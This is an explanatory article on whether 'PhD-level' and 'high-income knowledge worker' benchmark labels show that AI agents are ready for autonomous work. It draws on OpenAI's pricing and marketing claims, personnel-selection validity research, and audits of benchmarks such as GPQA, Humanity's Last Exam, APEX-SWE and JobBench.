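# Do "PhD-level" and "high-income knowledge worker" benchmarks show that AI agents are ready for autonomous work?

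## Where the labels come from and what "ready for autonomous work" means

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as files, a web browser or a code editor, to reach a goal. Companies that build agents often compare them to a PhD researcher, a well-paid professional or, more recently, an intern. Many of these comparisons are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks measure something narrower than the ability to do a person's whole job alone, and how much narrower depends on the benchmark. An employer who hears that an agent works at "PhD level" could still easily conclude that it can do all the work of someone with a doctorate, unsupervised.

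### The 2025 price list

In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, planned to sell agents at three monthly rates: $2,000 for "high-income knowledge workers", $10,000 for software development and $20,000 for "PhD-level" research. The top tier would have cost $240,000 a year, more than most people with doctorates earn.

The story drew on information that OpenAI had shared with investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents*. OpenAI told some of them that agents could eventually bring in 20 to 25% of its revenue, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents*, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had committed $3 billion to OpenAI's agents for that year. So the labels first went to investors deciding whether to fund the company, and only reached managers deciding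 whether to give work to agents second-hand.

The public learned little about the work itself. The one example for the $2,000 agent was evaluating sales leads, which means working out which potential customers deserve a salesperson's time. TechSpot noted that the details of the services remained unclear. Victor's *What OpenAI’s Sales Automation Software Can Do* described how OpenAI executives had already demonstrated lead-sorting in Japan with "deep research", a ChatGPT feature in the $200-a-month plan. An agent "for" high-income knowledge workers might be a tool they use or a substitute for them. The Decoder took the agents to be direct replacements for highly paid specialists, but in the next sentence described the $10,000 one as an assistant to experienced programmers.

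OpenAI does not appear to have sold the three tiers in that form. In 2026 it charged mostly for computation. In April it began selling seats for Codex, its coding agent, with no fixed fee and a bill based on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes (OpenAI, *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026). It closed the offer to new seats on its Business plan in June. On token-based enterprise agreements, OpenAI sets rates by model, not by the profession of whoever might otherwise do the work. In September, *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) linked another set of tiers to the cost of running always-on assistants. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that 100,000 academic researchers, the group the $20,000 label invoked, could have free access at roughly the level of the $200 plan.

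Heavy use can still reach the old figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices outside developers pay, or about $12,600 over a month of 21 working days. But that comes on top of the salary of a researcher who has not been replaced.

OpenAI has also started to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support conversation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Under these contracts the seller bears part of the cost of failure, so it has a reason to care about dependability that a monthly fee doesn't provide. Buyer and seller still have to agree on what counts as completed.

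### How "PhD-level" lost its qualifiers

The phrase "PhD-level" was in use before the price list. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth's engineering school. Golec (2024) wrote up the event for the school in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*. Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" in about a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. A critic in the college's student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), objected that the phrase apparently meant a better score on 448 multiple-choice questions.

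On September 12, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced its o1 series of models and wrote that a coming version "performs similarly to PhD students on challenging benchmark tasks" in physics, chemistry and biology. The company's technical post of the same day, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explains the comparison. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer questions from GPQA, a science exam, and o1 outscored them. The post also includes a caveat, missing from later versions of the label, that the result did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only more proficient at some of the problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

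Eleven months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced GPT-5 in much broader terms. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports Altman saying at a briefing that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4 like a college student, while GPT-5 was the first to feel "like a PhD-level expert". At the launch event, the description became "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* and a transcript on Coconote. Murati had limited the PhD comparison to "specific tasks" and had likened GPT-3 to a toddler rather than a high-school student. Neither Murati's comparisons nor Altman's came with a measurement that would settle which were right.

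OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), uses the phrase in a passage about tone. It says that using GPT-5 should feel like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence", next to remarks on flattery and unnecessary emojis. The same announcement makes a more relevant claim, that GPT-5 was comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases on an internal benchmark of knowledge work in over 40 occupations.

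Other companies used the label too. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called the chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything". Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that the GPT-5 launch might be "mostly marketing". Altman was more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said at the briefing that GPT-5 did not amount to it, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*.

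By 2026 OpenAI had begun describing its models in terms of work rather than degrees. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch text for a newer model, doesn't mention doctorates. It refers to "professional work" and to delegating tasks with greater confidence in the model's judgment. The human comparison came from a customer, the legal software company Harvey, which likened the model's approach to that of a discerning lawyer. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had built an "automated research intern", a target Altman had set in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction on well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Although an intern ranks below a PhD, this description is much more demanding than the 2024 comparison for o1, which concerned exam questions rather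 than days of work.

### Hassabis's objection

Demis Hassabis, who runs the competing lab Google DeepMind, called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense at the All-In Summit in September 2025 (full transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). He said current systems had "some capabilities that are PhD level", but general intelligence would mean performing at that level in all areas. As evidence, he pointed to chatbots that made mistakes in high-school maths or simple counting when a question was phrased in a certain way. He also said current systems lacked continual learning, the ability to be taught something new after training and adjust.

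Part of this is already out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-grade mathematics problems, and helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240. School arithmetic is no longer a good example of the weakness. OpenAI has also given the model a way to keep notes during long sessions in Codex and search earlier parts of them. This helps somewhat with remembering a project, but it falls short of what Hassabis meant by learning.

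The complaint about unevenness is better supported. In OpenAI's own tables, Astra scores 96.0% on the hard subset of GPQA, 59.3% on a test of computer use called Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI classifies as professional work. These tests have different scales and pass marks, so the gaps between the scores prove little by themselves, but nobody could have worked out the AutomationBench score from the GPQA score.

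### What the label can refer to

"PhD-level" and "high-income" can each be about the questions, about the people, or about the price.

If "PhD-level" describes the questions, it means they are hard enough that writing or answering them takes doctoral training. A hard question can still be short and complete and have a single correct answer, which is rare in research.

A label about people describes the credentials or pay of those who took the test or usually do the work. OpenAI's o1 comparison used this kind of label, since people with PhDs took the exam. But well-paid people also do plenty of work that doesn't explain their high pay. An executive may spend an hour of the day sorting sales leads, and an agent that sorts them well has taken over that hour of work.

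The price is the weakest evidence. A seller can base it on the salary the buyer might save or on the cost of computation. OpenAI's investors heard the $20,000 figure before the public had seen any test of a product at that price.

Someone who can answer doctoral exam questions has usually spent years choosing a problem, recovering from failed experiments and explaining results to colleagues, so an employer can treat a doctorate as evidence of abilities that no exam tested. For an AI model, each of those abilities needs separate evidence.

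OpenAI's stated purpose gives it an incentive to skip that evidence. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A company with that goal has good reason to describe its progress in terms of labour, and benchmark scores are the progress it can report every few months. Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also describes AGI as a driver of investment and of sales to businesses. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause about AGI that was long part of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Yet the charter's definition requires both autonomy and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work, and an exam score isn't evidence of either.

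### Agents, harnesses, tasks and jobs

To do work, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and time limits and determines what happens when it fills its context window or makes an error. The same model can score differently in different harnesses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, using OpenAI's own harness, which changed two settings. OpenAI also warns that its evaluation results can differ slightly from what ChatGPT users see, because the instructions and tools differ. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a buyer who uses another harness may get different results.

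A task is one piece of work with a defined output, or deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a corrected file. A job is a changing set of tasks plus the duty to decide which of them to do. Most job descriptions list the tasks and leave that duty implicit, perhaps because employers can assume people will take it on.

An agent is ready for autonomous work when an employer can give it the work without specifying each task or checking each output, and the harm from its errors is acceptable. It doesn't have to be perfect, since employees also make mistakes, and firms tolerate them or build in reviews. How much error is acceptable depends on the work. A clumsy sentence in an internal memo does little harm, but a wrong figure in a loan agreement may cost millions. It therefore makes little sense to call a model ready without specifying the kind of work, the harness, and the mistakes the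 firm can absorb.

### Four steps from the label to readiness

Four separate claims about what an agent can do lie between "PhD-level" and "ready for autonomous work." The example of a junior financial analyst, who builds company forecasts for a more senior colleague, helps show what each claim adds.

**Knowing the material.** Suppose the analyst is asked how a $10 rise in depreciation affects a company that pays tax at 25%. The analyst answers that net income falls by $7.50 and operating cash flow rises by $2.50, because depreciation uses no cash and saves $2.50 in tax. The question contains every fact needed to answer it. Exams test this kind of knowledge, and the comparison of o1 with PhDs was evidence of it. Benchmarks began with such knowledge because it is necessary for the job and easy to verify.

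**Completing a specified task.** The senior colleague hands over three years of a retailer's accounts and asks for a five-year cash-flow forecast in the firm's template, assuming 3% growth, with a two-page summary. The analyst has to find the lease payments in a footnote, link the formulas correctly and produce something a colleague can open and use. This is much harder than answering the question about depreciation. But the senior colleague has already chosen the company, the method and the growth rate, and those choices may have required the most valuable thinking.

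OpenAI's research intern fits the definition of this step because its tasks are well-defined and people direct it. Such systems' success rates depend heavily on the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures from November 2026. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed about three quarters of the complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

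Autonomous work has to be dependable without checks. Suppose the analyst updates forecasts for 40 companies every quarter and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.95^40, or about 13%, and on average two are wrong. The senior colleague doesn't know which ones. Unless the errors do little harm, someone has to check all 40, which uses up some of the time saved. An analyst who flags the doubtful cases ("the debt figure doesn't reconcile") is far more useful than one with the same error rate who never does.

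A success rate can include tasks that an agent completed with human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its researchers' sessions with coding agents and found that success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been trivial, but someone was watching closely enough to make them, so the work also took some of that person's time.

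**Doing a job whose tasks nobody has specified.** On a Friday afternoon, one of the 40 companies announces that it is restating last year's profits. Without being asked, a good analyst notices that two other forecasts used the same profit margin, sets aside the report due that evening, rebuilds all three models and warns the senior colleague that Monday's advice to a client relies on a wrong number. No template covers this, and much of the skill is knowing what the firm would want. The analyst also learns from this restatement and handles the next one better, so Hassabis's point about continual learning applies here.

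At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. When the company sorted its agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. Tokens are a crude measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's description of its own practice. OpenAI also reported that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek pointed out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

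Plenty of paid work never involves a problem like the restatement. OpenAI built an assistant for its own sales enquiries after it began getting thousands of leads a month, more than its staff could talk to. Buyers asked specific questions, such as which plan to choose or whether a product met healthcare rules, so each enquiry already specified most of the task. For work like this, an employer may need only an agent that answers reliably and passes on the questions it can't answer. The analyst's quarterly updates are fairly similar, and an agent could take them over well before anyone would let it handle the 40 companies unsupervised.

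## What lets a test score predict performance in a job

An employer can't watch the junior analyst work for five years before deciding whether to hire them, so the employer infers how they will perform from a degree, an interview and perhaps a test. Validity is psychologists' term for how well evidence supports such an inference. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) explains, following the measurement theorist Samuel Messick, that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, not to the test itself. A chemistry exam, for example, can be good evidence that a person knows chemistry but poor evidence that they can run a laboratory.

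### Content, construct and criterion

A test has content validity for a job if its tasks sample the work done in that job. A driving test with no driving would have little content validity, however hard its questions were. To support the claim that an agent performs at PhD level, a test would need tasks from across the work that people with doctorates do, including choosing a problem and rescuing a failed experiment. GPQA, the science exam behind OpenAI's 2024 comparison, covers only the part of that work that can be tested by questions with one right answer.

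A test may cover only a very small part of an office job. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, took 2,058 core tasks from 123 business, computing and management occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They had an AI model list the files and software that a practical exam of each task would need. A text-only exam without tools could cover 149 of the tasks, or 7%.

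A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. An applicant may fail a maths test because of poor English, for example. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks and gives an example from BBQ, a test of social bias. The item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. "PhD-level" benchmarks are presumably meant to measure expert scientific reasoning, but recall or skill at eliminating wrong options could perhaps produce the same score.

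Criterion validity is the extent to which a score predicts a separately measured outcome, such as a supervisor's rating a year later. Showing it for the PhD label would require evidence that models with higher exam scores do better research, or make fewer expensive mistakes, once a laboratory uses them. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with PhDs didn't provide this evidence, because it only compared their scores on the same exam. Employers care most about criterion validity, and there is about a century of data on it for human applicants.

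### What hiring tests predict about people

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, pooled 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. For each one, they estimated the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was .54 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, such as repairing a series of faulty electric motors. It was .51 for tests of general mental ability, based on data from more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, and .48 for job-knowledge tests.

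Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that the real relationships are considerably weaker than previously estimated. The disagreement is about a statistical correction. A firm that hires only high scorers can't see how low scorers would have performed, and scores and performance look less related among the people it hires than they are among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards.

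Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain the error in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Researchers took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants before hiring, but applied it to all studies, about 80% of which had tested current employees. Most of these employees had been hired on some basis other than the test, so hiring hadn't narrowed the range of their scores much and there was little to correct.

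| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that the higher scorer of two is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 63% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | 61% |
| General ability test | .51 | .31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | 52% |

The last column converts the 2022 correlation *r* into the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people also performs better in the job. If scores and performance jointly follow a normal distribution, this chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For an ability test, it is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

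Oh, Le and Roth dispute the revision, arguing that a narrow band of scores can matter among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only if the firm originally chose its staff by a method that correlates above .70 with the new test and took no more than about one applicant in ten. They doubt that this describes the typical study. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports an even lower figure for ability, .22, in studies from this century. One suggested reason is that the old data came largely from manufacturing, while supervisors now also rate teamwork.

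Credentials predict job performance less well than tests do. Schmidt and Hunter found a correlation of only .10 between years of education and job performance. Education largely determines which jobs a person can get, but among applicants for the same job, an extra year of it only weakly predicts who will do the job well. A doctorate works mainly as an entry requirement, and the term "PhD-level" gets its prestige from that role.

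In the revised figures, methods tied to the particular job generally predict performance better than measures of broad traits. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six predictors combined have a correlation of .61 with job performance, and that giving the ability test no weight lowers this only to .56. If something similar holds for AI, a buyer who has already seen an agent do samples of the actual work would learn little more from its exam results. Work samples are not conclusive either, since their correlation with job performance is only .33.

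### What a model's exam score leaves out

Schmidt and Hunter also explain why ability tests predict job performance. People with higher scores learn the job faster and learn more of it, and this knowledge makes their work better. The direct effect of ability on performance is only about 20% as large as its effect through job knowledge in non-supervisory jobs, and about half as large in supervisory jobs. An ability test therefore predicts performance mostly by predicting what an employee will learn after joining.

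That forecast means less for an AI model, which starts with far more textbook knowledge than any new employee but lacks continual learning, as Hassabis noted. EBR-bench, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has a model play a long strategy board game repeatedly. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models play reasonably well from the start but have improved little, if at all, with practice. This may not hold in an office, where the notes an agent keeps could help more with a firm's routines than they do with game strategy.

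Hiring tests also leave out abilities that every applicant has. Nobody checks whether a candidate analyst can remember what a colleague said a few days ago, or knows that a retailer can't have a negative number of shops. The correlation between test scores and job performance reflects only differences between applicants, so it can't show how much the job depends on abilities they all share. An employer can safely assume that a person has these abilities, but a model's exam score is no evidence of whether the model has them.

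Accountability is slightly different because ability tests don't measure it even in people. Schmidt and Hunter estimate a zero correlation between ability tests and integrity tests, which employers use to avoid hiring people who steal or drink at work. Yet integrity tests predict performance about as well as ability tests do in the revised estimates. Employers can manage without a measure of accountability in ability tests because an employee has a salary, a reputation and sometimes a licence to lose. An agent has none of these, and even a contract that pays the seller only for completed tasks won't make the agent stop and ask before it sends a doubtful figure.

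Exams for people are also designed around people's weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on it doesn't show how well a model handles awkward numbers. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in several wordings, because a person who can answer one version can usually answer the others. But small changes in wording can make a language model answer wrongly. The exam, or something very close to it, may also have been in the model's training text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, models' scores dropped significantly when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind.

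In one respect, test scores may predict job performance better for AI agents than for people. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach for a short time under observation, from typical performance over months. In the US Army's Project A, soldiers fixed a broken radio while an observer ticked off the steps, and most presumably tried harder than they would on an ordinary day. Boredom shouldn't make an agent do worse at work than on a test, but the agent might do worse if the buyer chooses a cheaper setting than the developer used for the benchmark.

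### The case for a general capability

The best argument that exam scores are evidence about work is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, only because of this correlation. The index also closely tracked the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete, until that measure saturated. If one general capability explains all these scores, a science exam measures it indirectly, and a model that has more of it should also draft better contracts. This reasoning is partly right for people, whose ability scores correlate at .48 with job-knowledge tests and .38 with work samples, according to Schmidt and Hunter.

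Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in models. Among benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension, those from different categories ranked models about as similarly as those from the same category. This held for models from both before and after October 2024. A general capability would produce this result, which weakens the claim that a "reasoning" benchmark measures reasoning in particular.

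Some of the agreement, though, comes from the tests' format. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of .275 and .138). The formats were multiple choice, exact answers, and free answers that an AI model grades. To save computation, Desai and colleagues also left out every test that takes more than one turn, so their correlations don't cover agents that work through a long series of actions.

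Epoch AI offers a more mundane explanation for the correlation. AI companies want each release to improve in many domains, so they may buy training data for one after another, which would make the scores rise together. In that case, there would be little reason to expect the same progress in work that no company has trained for. Epoch leaves the question open, but some of the capability is probably general. Epoch reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that it hasn't disclosed and that developers are unlikely to have trained on, and that they program almost as well in rare languages as in common ones.

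Even if exam scores correlate with job performance, the correlation only helps to rank models. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90% on an exam and complete 2, 4 and 6% of a set of office projects. The correlation is perfect, but the best model still fails 94% of the projects. A buyer could use the exam scores to choose among the three models, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough to use.

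These correlations also compare tests only with other tests. To establish criterion validity, someone would have to put many models into the same jobs and record errors, corrections and costs. Epoch suggests that a point on its index might one day translate into revenue. That would connect the index to something outside testing, though customers also pay for tools that they supervise closely.

### Which work the benchmarks contain

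When there is little criterion evidence, the case for a benchmark depends on how well it defines the ability and samples the work. To check this, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and coded each one by what it set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

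About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-English request. Nearly a third compared models with a human baseline, the comparison that labels like "PhD-level" depend on.

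The review has limits. Many of the 445 benchmarks were never intended as evidence about employment, and two experts coding the same paper reached only moderate agreement. The sample excludes benchmarks published by AI companies and ends before the recent tests built on professional work.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the work covered by 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks, with employment and pay across 1,016 US occupations. An AI model matched the tasks, or a sample of them for the larger benchmarks, to the kinds of work and activities in O*NET. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about nine in ten.

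Most of the benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management accounted for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%. The benchmarks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, and very few tasks involved dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the categories in the researchers' map of work domains, but a single task was enough for a category to count as covered.

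Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, because benchmark authors prefer work with clear instructions and easily verified answers. They acknowledge that programming is useful in many other fields, so an agent that writes good software may also help an accountant. But work that is hard to grade in a benchmark is often hard to check on the job too. The benchmarks therefore provide the least coverage in areas where an unsupervised agent's mistakes could go unnoticed for longest.

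### What the graders check

A benchmark can include the right work but grade only part of it. Hua and colleagues show this with APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks. One task is to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. The researchers wrote three deliberately wrong scripts: one uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the last scrambled every email address. All three passed the six tests, but one extra check that compared the uploaded rows with the source caught them all.

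They then reviewed the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 13, a deliverable could contain wrong data and still pass. In one of these, a script passed all 14 tests even though it never contacted the ticketing system it was supposed to archive and reported zero archived tickets. The researchers ran faulty scripts for two tasks and judged the rest by reading the test code. Two of them classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25. Of the 13 tasks with gaps, 11 produced many records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produced a single record or value.

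The audit shows that a pass on those 13 tasks isn't evidence that the data are right, although the next person to use the file would probably assume they are. It doesn't show that agents cheated or that half of the published passes are wrong.

Hua and colleagues examined one case from each of two other benchmarks. OfficeQA Pro is a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins, graded only on the final number. An agent that remembered the figure from training would score the same as one that found the right tables, although the benchmark is meant to test reasoning from documents. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts judge whole deliverables, which covers much more than a final number. But for a task that called for a tool to assess the risk of grant applicants, the public scoring checklist left out two of the stated requirements, including that the tool work for every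 type of applicant.

The researchers don't fault GDPval for leaving out the sign-off and record-keeping that would follow in a real grants office, because it was never presented as a test of them. An employer who wants to hand over the whole grant review would still need evidence about both.

### Whose work should a benchmark sample?

GDPval samples work from 44 occupations according to its economic value. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler stress that sampling from an official catalogue such as O*NET prevents benchmark designers from simply picking the tasks that suit them. But O*NET describes tasks in general terms, so someone still has to invent the files, the client and the instructions.

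In *GDPx*, written for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call sampling by share of GDP or by O*NET a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay off most, so their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. This sample makes sense for tracking the best models or deciding where to invest, but it is of little use to an insurer, and the revenue forecast behind it may be wrong.

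JobBench (2026) objects to economic value as the only guide for choosing tasks. It asks professionals in 35 occupations which work they want to hand over, and builds tasks from their answers. Reporters, for example, lose much of the day to verifying sources. In the reporter task, the agent gets a file on lead in Connecticut's drinking water and has to produce a pitch memo, a three-sheet workbook and a log of at least 15 sources. One trap in the file is that the state's figures exist only for 2017 to 2019, and later years are marked to show that the state didn't submit any. An agent that reads those gaps as zeros would wrongly report that the problem had gone away.

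GPT-5.4 led the May 2026 leaderboard with 38.9% of the weighted requirements. OpenAI and its competitors have released much stronger models since, so that score is out of date. The differences between occupations are still instructive. The same model scored 72 on tasks for secretaries and 12 on tasks for petroleum engineers, so an average over 35 occupations would mislead an employer in either field.

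JobBench's question is closer to the decision an employer faces about autonomous work, because it starts from delegation. But people who want to hand over a task may not be willing to leave the result unchecked. The reporter would gladly hand over hours of source-checking but would still be responsible for a false story.

Difficulty also affects what a score means. Kan and colleagues describe how much expertise it takes to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time. Such tasks help distinguish the best models from each other, but the top score of 12% on GDPx doesn't mean that agents can do 12% of the work in those fields. Estimating that share would require drawing tasks at random from a real workload, including the easy ones. Bean and colleagues found random sampling of any kind in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

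## Exams and research problems at doctoral level

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a clever person with a search engine should still get them wrong. The experts did not take the questions from a scientist's ordinary workload. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

### How GPQA led to a comparison with PhDs

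The test's makers tried the questions on two groups of people, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a paper that uses the test. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for errors they recognised in retrospect. Skilled non-experts, who were specialists in other fields, got 34%, even though they could use the whole web and spent more than 30 minutes on average on each question. A doctorate in physics was evidently little help with chemistry, so a model that does well in all three sciences has a breadth that is rare among people with doctorates.

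OpenAI's 2024 comparison used GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had answered wrongly. This selection removes many questions with faulty answer keys, but it also means the original experts can't serve as a baseline, because they answered every included question correctly. OpenAI therefore recruited new experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to a news story reposted as Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%, a difference of about 15 questions.

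Much of o1's average came from physics, where it scored 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI's table doesn't give the experts' scores by subject, so we can't tell whether o1 beat chemists at chemistry. A chemist who gets seven in ten of these questions right may still run a laboratory very well, because at work they can look things up, ask a colleague or do the experiment.

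### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer key

As models caught up with GPQA, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised a harder exam, *Humanity’s Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best. A question went on to human reviewers only if the leading models of the time had failed it. The exam now has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Every question has a multiple-choice or short exact answer that a computer can mark. Phan and colleagues caution that a high score alone would not suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

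Keeping only the questions that models fail increases the proportion with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. If models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, the filter removes 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to 21%.

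Human reviewers could have caught these questions, but they spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later audited the chemistry and biology questions that had no images. Using its own agents and human experts, it found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a LessWrong post, quotes FutureHouse blaming the incentives for question writers.

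Scale AI then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%, according to a September 2025 update to the post. The rate was 25% when disagreement among the experts was counted differently. Published papers can also be wrong, so an answer that conflicts with one may still be correct. But even at the lowest of these figures, a model with perfect knowledge of the literature would lose a lot of marks in these subjects. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

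### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes the following results, in per cent. The Claude models come from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Terminal-Bench Science tests how well agents carry out scientific research workflows with software tools.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
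| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 57.2 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 21.4 | 52.6 |

About seven questions separate the best of these models from the worst on GPQA Diamond, while the best score on Terminal-Bench Science is three times the worst. Claude Fable 5.1 got about two more GPQA questions right than Claude Fable 5, but more than doubled Claude Fable 5's score on the research workflows. Anyone who followed only the exam would have missed most of that improvement. The models were already far above the PhDs' 70% before the improvement, so passing that mark hadn't made them good at the workflows.

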